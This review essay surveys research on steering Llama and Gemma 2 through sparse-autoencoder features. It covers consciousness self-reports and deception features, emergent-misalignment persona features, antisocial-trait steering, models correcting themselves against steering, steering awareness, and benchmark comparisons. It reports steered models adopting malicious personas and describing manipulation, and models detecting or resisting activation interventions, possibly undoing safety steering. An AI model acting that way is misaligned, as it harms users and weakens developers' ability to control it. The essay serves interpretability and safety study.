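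Berg and colleagues don't claim that Llama is conscious. They acknowledge that it may imitate how people write about their inner lives without representing this as roleplay, in which case turning down roleplay features wouldn't stop the imitation. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a survey on which Berg gave feedback, similarly argues that the experiment rules out the idea that Llama is just telling users what they want to hear, but not the idea that it has absorbed a human habit of claiming consciousness.

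The survey also describes unpublished work by Berg, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who let two copies of Llama 3.3 70B talk to each other. The copies don't normally describe shared consciousness, but they began to when the researchers turned up features for sincerity. Pairs of Claude models do so without steering. Turning up features for sycophancy or agreeableness didn't have this effect, so not every friendly-sounding feature produces such talk. The researchers see the result as a counterpart to the deception result, and as tentative support for the idea that the usual disclaimer is a trained performance. But this interpretation again relies on the features' labels, and features for heartfelt writing might lead two chatbots into spiritual language whether or not they make the model more honest.

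### Checking the denials with a classifier

*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) tested whether models are truthful when they deny being sentient by training a classifier instead of steering the models. The classifier uses the residual stream at the end of a question to predict whether the true answer is yes, regardless of what the model goes on to say.

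For this, the researchers needed cases where the model's answer differs from what it seems to know. They created some by instructing the model always to answer yes, or always no. For others, they asked whether the model knows things like how to build explosives, since models often deny this knowledge. They then tried the classifier on new questions about fraud and hacking. It gave a high probability of yes even when Qwen3 32B denied the knowledge, and the results for Llama 3.1 70B were similar. Two other kinds of classifier failed this test, so the researchers relied mainly on the logistic regression, which passed.

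They asked 51 general questions about sentience, then repeated them after a self-referential prompt like the one Berg and colleagues used. The table shows the average probability of yes for Llama 3.1 70B, first in the model's own output and then according to the classifier.

| Who the question is about | Normal prompt: output | Normal prompt: classifier | Self-referential prompt: output | Self-referential prompt: classifier |
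|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Language models in general | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| The model itself | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

With the normal prompt, the classifier's estimate matched Llama's denials of sentience. The self-referential prompt doubled the probability that Llama would call itself sentient but barely changed the classifier's estimate. This suggests that the prompt changed Llama's answers more than what it represented as true.

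The prompt also greatly lowered Llama's confidence that humans are sentient, so confusion may explain part of the change. Most of the increase came from a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states.

Kaiser and Enderby see some tension between their own findings and the steering result, but suggest the two could be reconciled if turning down the features puts Llama into a state where it believes it is sentient, rather than stopping it from lying about a belief it already had. They propose testing this by running the classifier on a steered model. Their own experiments used an earlier Llama model and no steering, so they can't settle the question.

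Agreement between the classifier and the output also doesn't show that a self-description is accurate. When asked whether it had senses such as hearing and touch, which it lacks, Llama gave an average probability of 0.58, and the classifier gave 0.54. The researchers think models often misread these questions as being about the user.

### Persona features in Llama 3.1 8B

Arditi's work on personas instead uses features to explain a change in behaviour that is visible in a model's text. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* traces this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o to a few features for undesirable personas, especially a toxic one.

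In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), Arditi looked for similar features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

1. Train SAEs on the original model, with an L0 of 64. The training text was about 70% general text and 30% chat, with a little misaligned text.
2. Fine-tune the model on bad medical advice until it also behaves badly on other subjects.
3. Give both models the same prompts, record the residual stream just before each reply, and subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
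4. Find the 200 features in each layer whose decoder directions are closest to this difference.
5. Steer the original model with each one and measure how far it shifts the answers to 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet.

The features with the largest effects were mostly in layers 7 to 11. Arditi chose ten from layer 11 based on the steering results, labels written by Claude, and the texts that activate each feature.

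Steering with some of these features changed Llama's character. Feature 87027 is active on jailbreak prompts that ask for an evil persona. With it turned up, Llama asked for a nuclear meltdown when offered a wish, and invited Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot to dinner. Turning up feature 16205, for psychological manipulation, made Llama describe how it would isolate and shame people who disobeyed it. Feature 110281 is active on requests for nonsense. Turning it up replaced Llama's advice on making quick money with instructions for opening a rift in time using a folded paper clip.

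These single replies don't show how often each feature has this effect. Arditi's ablation test is stronger evidence. Arditi set all ten features to zero in the fine-tuned model and collected 64 replies to each of eight questions. Misaligned replies became significantly less common but didn't disappear, and the text stayed coherent. This suggests that the fine-tuned model's bad behaviour depends partly on these features. Removing ten equally active features chosen at random would show how specific this dependence is.

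However, the ten features also grew stronger, though by less, in a version that Arditi trained on good medical advice, so a stronger persona feature doesn't necessarily mean a model is misaligned. The post also supports Goodfire's preference for chat data. In an initial comparison at layer 11, SAEs trained on general text yielded far fewer features relevant to misalignment than SAEs trained on chat.

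### Antisocial traits, and a deception test that didn't move

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, compared two ways of choosing features to steer Llama 3.3 70B toward the "Dark Triad" of personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). They chose three features by searching the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic". To choose another three, they had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one, and took the features that best separated the two sets of replies.

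At a strength of 0.4, both the contrast features and the label features raised the model's score on a personality questionnaire, but only the contrast features changed its choices in 12 invented situations, such as whether to report a colleague's mistake for personal gain. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score for these choices rose from 1.38 to 2.15 with the contrast features and was 1.33 with the label features. The researchers conclude that features chosen by label may change what a model reports about itself without changing what it does. That would be a problem for the consciousness experiment, which describes its features by their labels and uses a self-report as its main result.

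The label and contrast features were harder to tell apart in a separate set of moral dilemmas. The label features raised the share of harmful choices from 20% to 46% where harm did little good, and to 56% where it did more. The contrast features had similar effects. Turning the contrast features down, which should have made the model kinder, also raised the shares, to 40% and 36%. Some of the increase may come from disturbing the model rather than from any particular trait. The "behaviour" in these tests is also ratings on a questionnaire rather than actions. For the 12 situations, the paper reports a change of 0.77 points and a very large effect size of 10.62, which partly reflects how little the five repeated runs varied.

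Berg and Lulla also report that steering made the model more exploitative without making it more deceptive. One of their two deception tests is a game in which the model advises another player. The model made the same choices in every condition, even when a prompt told it to be deeply Machiavellian, and it picked the same message when the researchers swapped the payoffs, so the game is a weak test of deception. The other test is more informative. It uses 12 situations, two of which involve deceiving someone, and steering left both of those at the lowest score, 1. The Machiavellian prompt raised the average for all 12 to 4.83, which was possible only if it raised the score on at least one of those two.

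Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have protected the model against deception in particular. A simpler explanation is that the features they chose have little to do with lying.

### From behaviour to honesty and experience

With suitable controls, steering can show that a feature makes certain statements or choices more common, and ablation can show that the model was already relying on the feature. Arditi's conclusions are mostly of this kind. It is harder to tell from steering whether Llama is honest, because honesty depends on how its answer relates to what it represents as true, and steering may change both. If Llama claims to be conscious more often when steered, it could have stopped lying, come to hold a false belief, or become more likely to produce a different kind of sentence.

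We could treat the claims as evidence of experience only if we also had reason to think that Llama's reports depend on the states they describe. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced such statements through the training of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example conversations used afterwards. The models' answers also changed with the wording of the question, and even more when Šekrst left out the chat format. Šekrst concluded that neither denials nor affirmations produced by training are evidence about what a model experiences. The study didn't cover Llama, and its models had at most 1.4 billion parameters.

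A model's reports can also fail to reflect a state that researchers know is there. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that put a "pain state" into a model's activations. According to the paper, the state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. The model could learn to name the state without error. Without that training, however, it did not report the state more often than in matched controls, with one exception of 2.2 percentage points.

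## Why does Llama 3.3 70B sometimes correct itself while it is being steered?

The effect of steering on Llama 3.3 70B sometimes changes partway through a reply, though most steering experiments add the same vector at every token and score the reply as a whole. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked the model how to calculate probability while strengthening a feature for lists of human body positions. Llama began by telling the user to stand with both feet together, lean forward and count how often they felt a "zap". After a similar passage about sitting, while the researchers were still adding the feature at the same strength, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised and explained probability properly, apart from a stray reference to Snell's law in optics.

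They call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR), meaning that the model recovers from irrelevant steering by itself while it is writing. Their control experiments only partly support what the name implies, that something inside the model detects the steering and resists it.

### Derailing an answer by a set amount

The researchers used 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet, and steered with randomly chosen features. For each question, they first excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answers, so that the steering would be off topic. Where a dictionary came with labels, they also dropped the more abstract half of the features. They write that models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal and that a judge finds it harder to spot.

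The researchers then added the chosen feature's decoder direction at every generated token. Because features differ in how much they disturb a model, they searched for a separate strength for each one, aiming for first attempts that scored 30 out of 100 on average. Without steering, the models averaged about 88 to 92. Few individual scores were near 30, because most first attempts either stayed mostly on topic or went completely wrong. If those that stayed mostly on topic scored around 90, they made up roughly a third of first attempts.

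Claude 4.5 Haiku judged the replies. It counted a new attempt only where the model explicitly started over, with words like "let me try again", and gave each attempt its own score. Four other judge models mostly agreed with it about which replies contained a restart, and all of them ranked Llama 3.3 70B first.

### Three rates

The study reports three rates:

- **Restart rate:** the share of all replies with more than one attempt (the paper calls this the multi-attempt rate).
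- **Improvement rate:** among replies with a restart, the share in which the last attempt scored higher than the first.
- **ESR rate:** the share of all replies that both restarted and improved.

The third is the product of the other two:

$$\text{ESR rate} = \text{restart rate} \times \text{improvement rate}$$

Llama 3.3 70B had a restart rate of 7.4% and an ESR rate of 3.8%, so its improvement rate was $3.8 / 7.4 \approx 51\%$. Out of 1,000 steered replies, about 74 contained a restart. The last attempt was better in about 38 of those and no better in the other 36.

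An improvement rate of 51% isn't impressive in itself, because close to half of second attempts would score higher even if they were no better than first ones on average. A one-point gain also counts as much as the jump from 0 to 75 in the probability example. The restart rate is the firmer finding, because the models never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering clearly caused the restarts.

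### Five models

McKenzie and colleagues ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, using Goodfire's dictionaries for the Llama models and Gemma Scope for the Gemma models. The 0.4% figure for Llama 3.1 8B comes from their web page about the study.

| Model | Steered layer | Depth in the model | Replies | Restart rate | ESR rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 41% | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
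| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 59% | 4,512 | At most 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 48% | 4,914 | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 | 62% | 4,668 | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 62% | 4,948 | 0.1% | At most 0.1% |

Larger models may resist steering more, and there is some outside support for this. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary steering vectors were less effective on the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 than on the 7B version, with effectiveness falling as size increased.

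But comparing these five models doesn't isolate the effect of size. The only one above 27B is also a Llama model, and it belongs to a later release than Llama 3.1 8B, so its training differs too. The largest Gemma 2 model is more than ten times the size of the smallest, yet none of the Gemma 2 models reaches an ESR rate of 1%. The behaviour may need a model larger than 27B, or Google's training may not produce it. McKenzie and colleagues say that they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. Testing Llama 3.1 70B as well would have shown whether the later release matters at a fixed size.

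The measure may also miss recoveries in the smaller models, since it doesn't count replies that gradually return to the question without an explicit correction. The researchers tried a second judge that looked for these gradual recoveries, then had a person rate 40 of the replies without seeing its scores. The person gave an average of only 3.3 to the replies that the judge had scored at least 8 out of 10, some of which had never gone off topic. The researchers therefore dropped this judge, and it remains unknown how often the models recover gradually.

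### Steering at the wrong layer

Another difference between the models is that Goodfire trained its 70B dictionary on layer 50, but the researchers added its directions at layer 33. Steering at layer 50 gave far less coherent replies, according to *Endogenous Steering Resistance* (Hodgeson, 2026), an essay from AE Studio, the company behind the study.

A direction learned at layer 50 might mean something else at layer 33, so the labels could be less reliable than usual. The researchers' check with vectors that didn't come from a dictionary makes this less of a worry. To make these vectors, they ran 200 random Wikipedia titles through the model, recorded the activations at the steering layer and subtracted the average. Steering with 62 of them gave an ESR rate of 3.6% over 278 replies, almost the same as with features. The 95% confidence interval is 2.0% to 6.5%, so the rates might still differ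 somewhat.

The more serious problem is that almost 60% of the 70B model's layers come after layer 33, where it was steered, while only about 40% of Llama 3.1 8B's layers came after its steering point. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the extra layers help the 70B model correct the disturbance. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that successive layers pull a steered activation back towards the kinds of activation that occur naturally. If this is right, Llama 3.1 8B might recover more often when steered at layer 13, which would also leave almost 60% of its layers.

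The researchers chose layer 33 because it gave better results, which they acknowledge could introduce bias. They gave Gemma 2 27B a similar advantage by testing two layers and keeping the one with more ESR.

Restarts in the 70B model also depended on steering strength and were most common slightly below the calibrated level. Weak steering left the model nothing to correct, and strong steering reduced its text to repetition. The exact strength at which restarts peak is uncertain, because each strength tested had only about 226 replies and the highest restart rate, 2.7%, amounts to about six of them.

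### Reading its own off-topic text

A model that restarts its reply might have detected the change to its activations, or it might have responded to the text it had already written, as it would to any other strange text. To test the second explanation, the researchers took the openings of off-topic replies that Llama 3.3 70B had written under steering. They placed each one at the start of a new reply, a technique called prefilling, and let the model continue without steering.

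| Condition | Replies | Restarts | Restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled with 500 characters, unsteered | 200 | 7.0% | About 95% |
| Prefilled with 1,100 characters, unsteered | 192 | 13.5% | About 95% |
| Prefilled with 1,500 characters, unsteered | 177 | 11.3% | About 95% |
| Prefilled with 2,000 characters, unsteered | 109 | 11.9% | About 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | — | 2–3% | About 50% |

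The unsteered model restarted too, so the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and Llama need not be detecting the steering. The unsteered model's second attempt also succeeded nearly every time, so steering makes that attempt much worse.

The table also suggests that steering makes restarts rarer, though this is less certain. The researchers needed long off-topic passages for the prefills, so they left out questions on which Llama had corrected itself early. This lowered the steered restart rate to 2–3%, from 7.4% in the main experiment. If the 7.4% rate is used instead, the difference between steering and the shortest prefills disappears.

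If the effect is real, experiments on another model suggest one possible reason. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 tends to apologise when someone prefills its reply with a word that doesn't fit. It apologised less often when the researchers had added a vector for that word to its activations beforehand. Adding the vector afterwards didn't reduce the apologies. Steering Llama towards body positions might likewise make a paragraph about body positions look to the model like what it had meant to write.

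*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes how a model could compare its text with such an intention. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B open requests like "Think of a food", sometimes prefilled its answer with a food they had chosen, and then asked it whether the answer had been prefilled. The model could often tell. When they replaced what it had stored at the user's question with what it stores there for a request about the prefilled food, it stopped reporting the prefill. The model therefore seems to store a planned topic at the user's question and compare its answer with that topic.

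G. and Lindsey also found that instruct models predict the next token with more confidence after their own text than after another model's. This difference was close to zero in models of about 2B parameters and largest at about 70B. That fits the five-model comparison, but G. and Lindsey didn't steer the models off topic or count restarts, so it is only a possible explanation for the restarts.

### Staying on topic afterwards

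Restarting is one thing, but the model also has to write the rest of the answer while the steering continues. Here again its own text could do the work, since a few sentences about probability make further sentences about probability more likely. McKenzie and colleagues measured how much this explains, using 447 replies in which the 70B model had restarted and improved. A judge scored only how relevant the continuation was, under three conditions:

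- With steering and no earlier text to build on, the average was 8.7.
- When the model continued under steering from an on-topic passage written without steering, it was 30.4. The passage was as long as the text after the real correction.
- The text that Llama had actually written after correcting itself averaged 54.5.

On-topic text raised the score by about 22 points and a real correction raised it by about 46, so ordinary on-topic continuation accounts for roughly half of the recovery.

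The researchers offer several explanations for the other half. Llama's own correction may be more effective context than a neutral passage. In the probability example, the correction states that the earlier methods aren't real, which a passage from an ordinary answer wouldn't do. Correcting itself might also activate other internal mechanisms, or the model might use the steering as a sign of what to suppress.

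However, the comparison probably exaggerates the unexplained half. In all 447 replies, the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the third condition contains only successes, while the other two include whatever the model wrote. Scoring the text after every restart, including the failures, would be fairer and presumably give a figure lower than 54.5.

### Removing 26 features

The researchers also looked for features that contribute to the restarts. They paired Llama's normal answers with the wrong questions, such as an answer about composting with a question about fractions. Comparing these pairs with the correct ones in Ember's contrastive search gave 26 features. They then steered the model as before while holding all 26 at zero. As a control, they removed three sets of 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the original 26.

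| Condition | Replies | First-attempt score | Restart rate | ESR rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 4,877 | 26.3 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 4,875 | 27.4 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed | 14,450 | 27.1 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Removing the selected features cut the restart rate by about 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random ones didn't reduce it. With nearly 5,000 replies in each condition, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. First attempts were no worse, so the features seem to affect whether the model restarts rather than how well it writes.

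It's less clear what the 26 features represent. The researchers first called them off-topic detectors, then changed this to "self-correction-associated" after reviewers objected. Only 14 were clearly more active on off-topic text. One has a label about hesitation in speech, which sounds relevant, but others have labels about acknowledgments in academic papers and document formatting. As a group, they were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of self-corrected replies as in replies that were right from the start, but that may only be because the text was off-topic. Off-topic replies in which Llama never restarted would make a better comparison.

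A test on 20 new questions adds little evidence. The paper reports that removing features reduced ESR by 30–45% on these questions, but that range fits the results for two subsets of the features, not the full set. Removing the 18 features that were more active off topic lowered the ESR rate from 5.0% to 3.3%, and removing the other 8 lowered it to 2.9%. Removing all 26 lowered it only to 3.8%, a reduction of about a quarter. Each condition had around 240 replies, so this last drop is from about 12 recoveries to 9. It is still odd that removing the 8 features had any effect, since detectors of off-topic text should have been in the other group.

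Hodgeson points out that most of the effect remains when all 26 features are removed. The remaining restarts may come from other features, other layers or the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

### More restarts, but no better ones

An instruction in the prompt had a much larger effect. The researchers added a sentence to each question telling the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed that it was drifting. The 70B model's restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and its ESR rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Its first attempts were about as bad as before, and the improvement rate stayed near half (14.8 / 31.7 is 47%). The effect was smaller in smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose ESR rate rose from 0.4% to 2.2%.

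The researchers also tried to train Llama 3.1 8B to correct itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers that began with an unrelated subject, such as Roman aqueducts in a reply about fractions, then admitted the mistake and answered properly. They trained Llama only on the part from the admission onward, so it wouldn't learn to go off topic. Nine training sets mixed these examples with normal answers, in proportions from 10% to 90%.

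The model restarted more often under steering when its training set contained more examples of self-correction. Its ESR rate reached 18.3%, far above the untrained 70B model's. The improvement rate stayed flat, so the whole gain came from extra attempts. The model didn't recover more reliably even though it had trained on good answers to the same 38 questions. McKenzie and colleagues caution that they tried only one training method and that none of the training took place under steering. A model trained to recover while being steered might do better.

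### Consequences for research and safety

Restarts can distort measurements of a steered feature's effect. A single score for a whole reply can average a derailed beginning with a corrected end, and so understate the effect. Researchers can avoid this by counting restarts separately or scoring each attempt. The prompt's wording also matters, because one sentence about staying on topic quadrupled the restarts. Two groups that steer the same feature with different system prompts could therefore reach different conclusions about its strength. However, more than 92% of steered replies contained no restart, even in conditions chosen to produce them.

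A model may also be able to detect that it is being steered. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector for a concept to their activations. Llama 3 70B detected 1.7% of the vectors before training and 86.9% afterwards, with no false alarms. But in a test that steered five models, not including the 70B, towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five were easier to steer after the training. Llama 3 8B, for example, gave the intended wrong answer 33.0% of the time before training and 42.6% after. A model's ability to report steering is therefore a poor guide to whether it will recover from it.

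McKenzie and colleagues suggest that resistance to steering might protect a model against someone who tampers with its activations, and that an instruction in the prompt could strengthen that protection with little effort. They also warn that resistance might undo steering that a developer uses to prevent harmful replies, because the model cannot distinguish that steering from tampering.

The experiments don't show that either happens. The steering was towards subjects unrelated to the question, and was strong enough to ruin most answers. A developer who steers a model towards honesty or refusal would normally do it gently enough that the model still answers sensibly, so there might be no obvious mistake in the text to trigger a restart. Honesty and refusal are also abstract concepts, and the study filtered out abstract features because models seldom recognise them as out of place. The study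 lists steering towards harmful content or honesty as an open question.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post that cites the Llama result, argues that the range of useful steering strengths may shrink as models improve, and that developers shouldn't rely on steering for safety. In a small test, Gemma 3 models were asked what kind of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while being steered to answer "owl". Small models gave the wrong answer at some strengths, but the largest became incoherent before it could be steered to that answer. The test used a very simple steering vector and only a few questions, and commenters replied that better methods might still work on larger models. The post also suggests that larger models may store facts more redundantly, which would make a false answer hard to induce even without self-correction.

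AE Studio is continuing the work with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, according to AE Studio's *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast*. Hodgeson says the next experiments will cover more models and safety-critical uses of steering.

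## Do the Llama results agree with those on Gemma 2?

Gemma 2, Google's 2024 family of open models, is the other main family used to study feature steering. None of its three sizes corrected itself under steering as often as Llama 3.3 70B did, but on broader questions the results for the two families mostly agree. Prompting usually works better than steering a single feature, steering works only within a narrow range of strengths, and the results depend heavily on which feature the researcher picks. It's harder to say whether one family is easier to steer, because few studies have given both the same test, and the same steering strength can be a large change in Llama and a negligible one in Gemma.

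### Gemma Scope beside the Llama dictionaries

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features in total. Each dictionary comes in several versions with different values of L0, making more than 2,000 versions in all. The Llama Scope dictionaries all have a target L0 of about 50, so the effect of sparsity on steering is much easier to study in Gemma.

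| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Goodfire's dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Base or instruct | Base, plus a few for 9B instruct | Base | Instruct |
| Training text | Same mix as Gemma 1's pretraining text | SlimPajama | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Layers | All of 2B (26) and 9B (42), 3 of 46 in 27B | All 32 | One per model |
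| Features per dictionary | 16,384 to about 1 million | 32,768 or 131,072 | About 65,000 before filtering |
| Activation function | JumpReLU | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | ReLU |
| Steering tests | 500 concepts, exam questions, refusal, emotions | Exam questions, refusal, emotions, toxicity, coffee | Auto Steer, deception, personality, self-correction |

The activation functions of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope differ less than their names suggest, since both end up with thresholds. Llama Scope sets its threshold after training. Gemma Scope learns one for each feature during training, with a loss that counts the active features instead of adding up their activations:

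$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\#\{i : f_i(\mathbf{x}) \neq 0\}$$

This penalty is the same for an active feature whether its activation is 1 or 100, so it doesn't cause shrinkage. People rated features from JumpReLU, TopK and gated dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B as about equally interpretable. The choice of activation function is therefore unlikely to explain any large difference between the families.

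The base-model dictionaries in both sets also carry over to instruct models. Lieberum and colleagues could test this more directly than the Llama Scope team because they had trained some dictionaries on the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B. On that model's own replies, the base dictionaries raised the prediction loss almost as little as the instruct ones, but left somewhat more variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how much the model uses its existing features, and adds a few chat-specific ones that hardly affect the next token.

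If that is right, a base dictionary could pass the loss test and still lack some features that matter for a chatbot's style, as Goodfire feared. Gemma Scope's instruct dictionaries can't settle this because they were trained on ordinary documents placed inside the chat format, not real conversations.

Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

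### Five hundred concepts on Gemma

*AxBench*, whose scoring method Louapre borrowed for the Eiffel Tower, tests steering on a much larger scale. It covers the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each. For each layer, the researchers took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, and treated each one as follows:

1. The model answers ten everyday instructions at 14 steering strengths. Each strength is a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, which the researchers add to the residual stream along the feature's direction.
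2. An LLM judge scores each reply from 0 to 2, using the same three criteria and harmonic mean as in Louapre's test.
3. The researchers pick the best strength on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five.

For the prompting condition, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction. The trained methods in the table learned each concept from at most 144 examples. LoReFT and LoRA are fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of weights. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer toward it.

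| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
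| SAE feature chosen from examples | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |

A reply scores below 1 only if it gets a zero on some criterion, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the replies steered with an SAE feature failed at least one criterion. Prompting was also far from perfect, and at least a quarter of the prompted replies on the 2B model scored zero.

The prompting score was about half again as high on the 9B model as on the 2B model, while the SAE scores stayed the same. This makes sense if the larger model is mainly better at following written instructions, since adding a vector to its activations does not use that ability.

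In Louapre's test on Llama, as on Gemma 2, prompting scored higher than steering, with 1.67 for a prompt and 0.44 for the Eiffel Tower feature. Both scores are higher than the corresponding scores on Gemma 2, but they don't show that Llama is easier to steer, because Louapre handpicked one feature for a famous landmark and used a different judge.

Inaccurate labels may be part of the trouble on Gemma. A prompt states the concept in words, but a feature chosen by its label can only work if the label is right. AxBench says that Neuronpedia's labels lean toward particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. To get around this, it ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated examples with the concept from examples without it. These features detected concepts much better. Given one text with the concept and one without, the labelled feature ranked them correctly about 70% of the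 time and the newly chosen one about 92%. But steering got slightly worse, as the last row of the table shows.

### Choosing features by what they change

Because a good detector may steer poorly, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov proposed in 2025 choosing features by their effect on the model's output instead, and found that SAE steering then works well, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*

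That study goes on to propose a selection test of its own. It takes the model's probabilities $p_j$ for the $k$ most likely next tokens and computes

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

once normally and once with the feature amplified. Features that change $C_k$ the most, in either direction, become candidates for steering. The study treats a low $C_k$ as a sign of confidence, which isn't always correct. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 3.1, while three equally likely tokens give 1.1. The mix-up does no harm here because the method uses only the size of the change.

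Across Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, features chosen this way scored 52.5% higher than features chosen by Arad and colleagues' measure. Some of that gain may come from the procedure, because the researchers sorted the features into several groups, tested them, and kept the best group for each dictionary. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

The study found a weak link between interpretability and steering that varied by model, with rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.31 on the two Gemma models and 0.46 on Qwen. The link disappeared after the researchers selected features by their effect on the output. This may be because less interpretable dictionaries contain more features that do very little, so interpretability stops being informative once selection removes them. However, according to the paper's outline of its method, this second comparison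 used each dictionary's improvement from selection, which could be unrelated to interpretability even if the dictionary's final score were related to it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went back to the labels. They relabelled Gemma Scope features for Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own questions:

1. For each feature and each tag, they predicted that a post had the tag if the feature was active on more than a certain share of its tokens.
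2. They scored each pairing by how well the predictions matched the real tags. The score rewards a feature for being active on most posts with the tag and on few others, with an adjustment so that common and rare tags are comparable.
3. They dropped tags with too few posts, and features that did badly on Arad and colleagues' output measure.
4. They kept the 50 best pairings.

They then clamped each feature at 20 strengths between 100 and 575 and chose the best. The steered replies scored close to LoRA on AxBench's scale. In AxBench, LoRA scored about 0.6 on the 9B model, three or four times as much as the SAE features, though prompting still did better.

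AxBench sampled concepts from the whole list of labels and used whatever features came with them. Jørgensen and Hansen instead searched for the features with the clearest meanings, removed those with little effect on the output, and tested only the rest. Their result shows that some Gemma Scope features steer nearly as well as light fine-tuning, but not that someone with a particular concept in mind will find such a feature.

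Jørgensen and Hansen also attribute the improvement to choosing a separate strength for each feature, and describe AxBench as using one strength for all features. But AxBench also chose a strength for each concept, using only five instructions to do so, while Jørgensen and Hansen used 20. More careful tuning may therefore explain some of the improvement.

### One method on both families

*CorrSteer* applies the same procedure to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The model first answers a large set of questions. The researchers then correlate each feature's activation on the tokens the model writes with whether the answer is correct. In each layer, they add the feature with the highest correlation at its average activation on correct answers, so the strength needs no separate tuning. A pruned version keeps only the layers where the chosen feature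 improves results on a validation set.

The table gives percentages for Gemma 2 2B. BBQ tests for social bias, and its ambiguous questions don't contain enough information to blame anyone. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests that the model should refuse.

| Test | Unsteered | One feature per layer | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.5 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
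| HarmBench | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K | 54.4 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

The paper's abstract names both models, but the gains it reports, 3.3 points on MMLU and 27.1 on HarmBench, are for Gemma, not Llama.

On Llama, the pruned version did best overall. The number of layers it kept ranged from 27 of 31 for HarmBench to 5 for MMLU-Pro, with 24 for MMLU and 14 for ambiguous BBQ questions. On Gemma it kept 7 of 25 layers for BBQ. The researchers suggest that Llama Scope's features mix more concepts and so benefit more from pruning. In one example, an unsteered Llama without safety training was asked for instructions on stealing enriched uranium and gave details about the facility, while the steered model said that it didn't know and wasn't a nuclear physicist.

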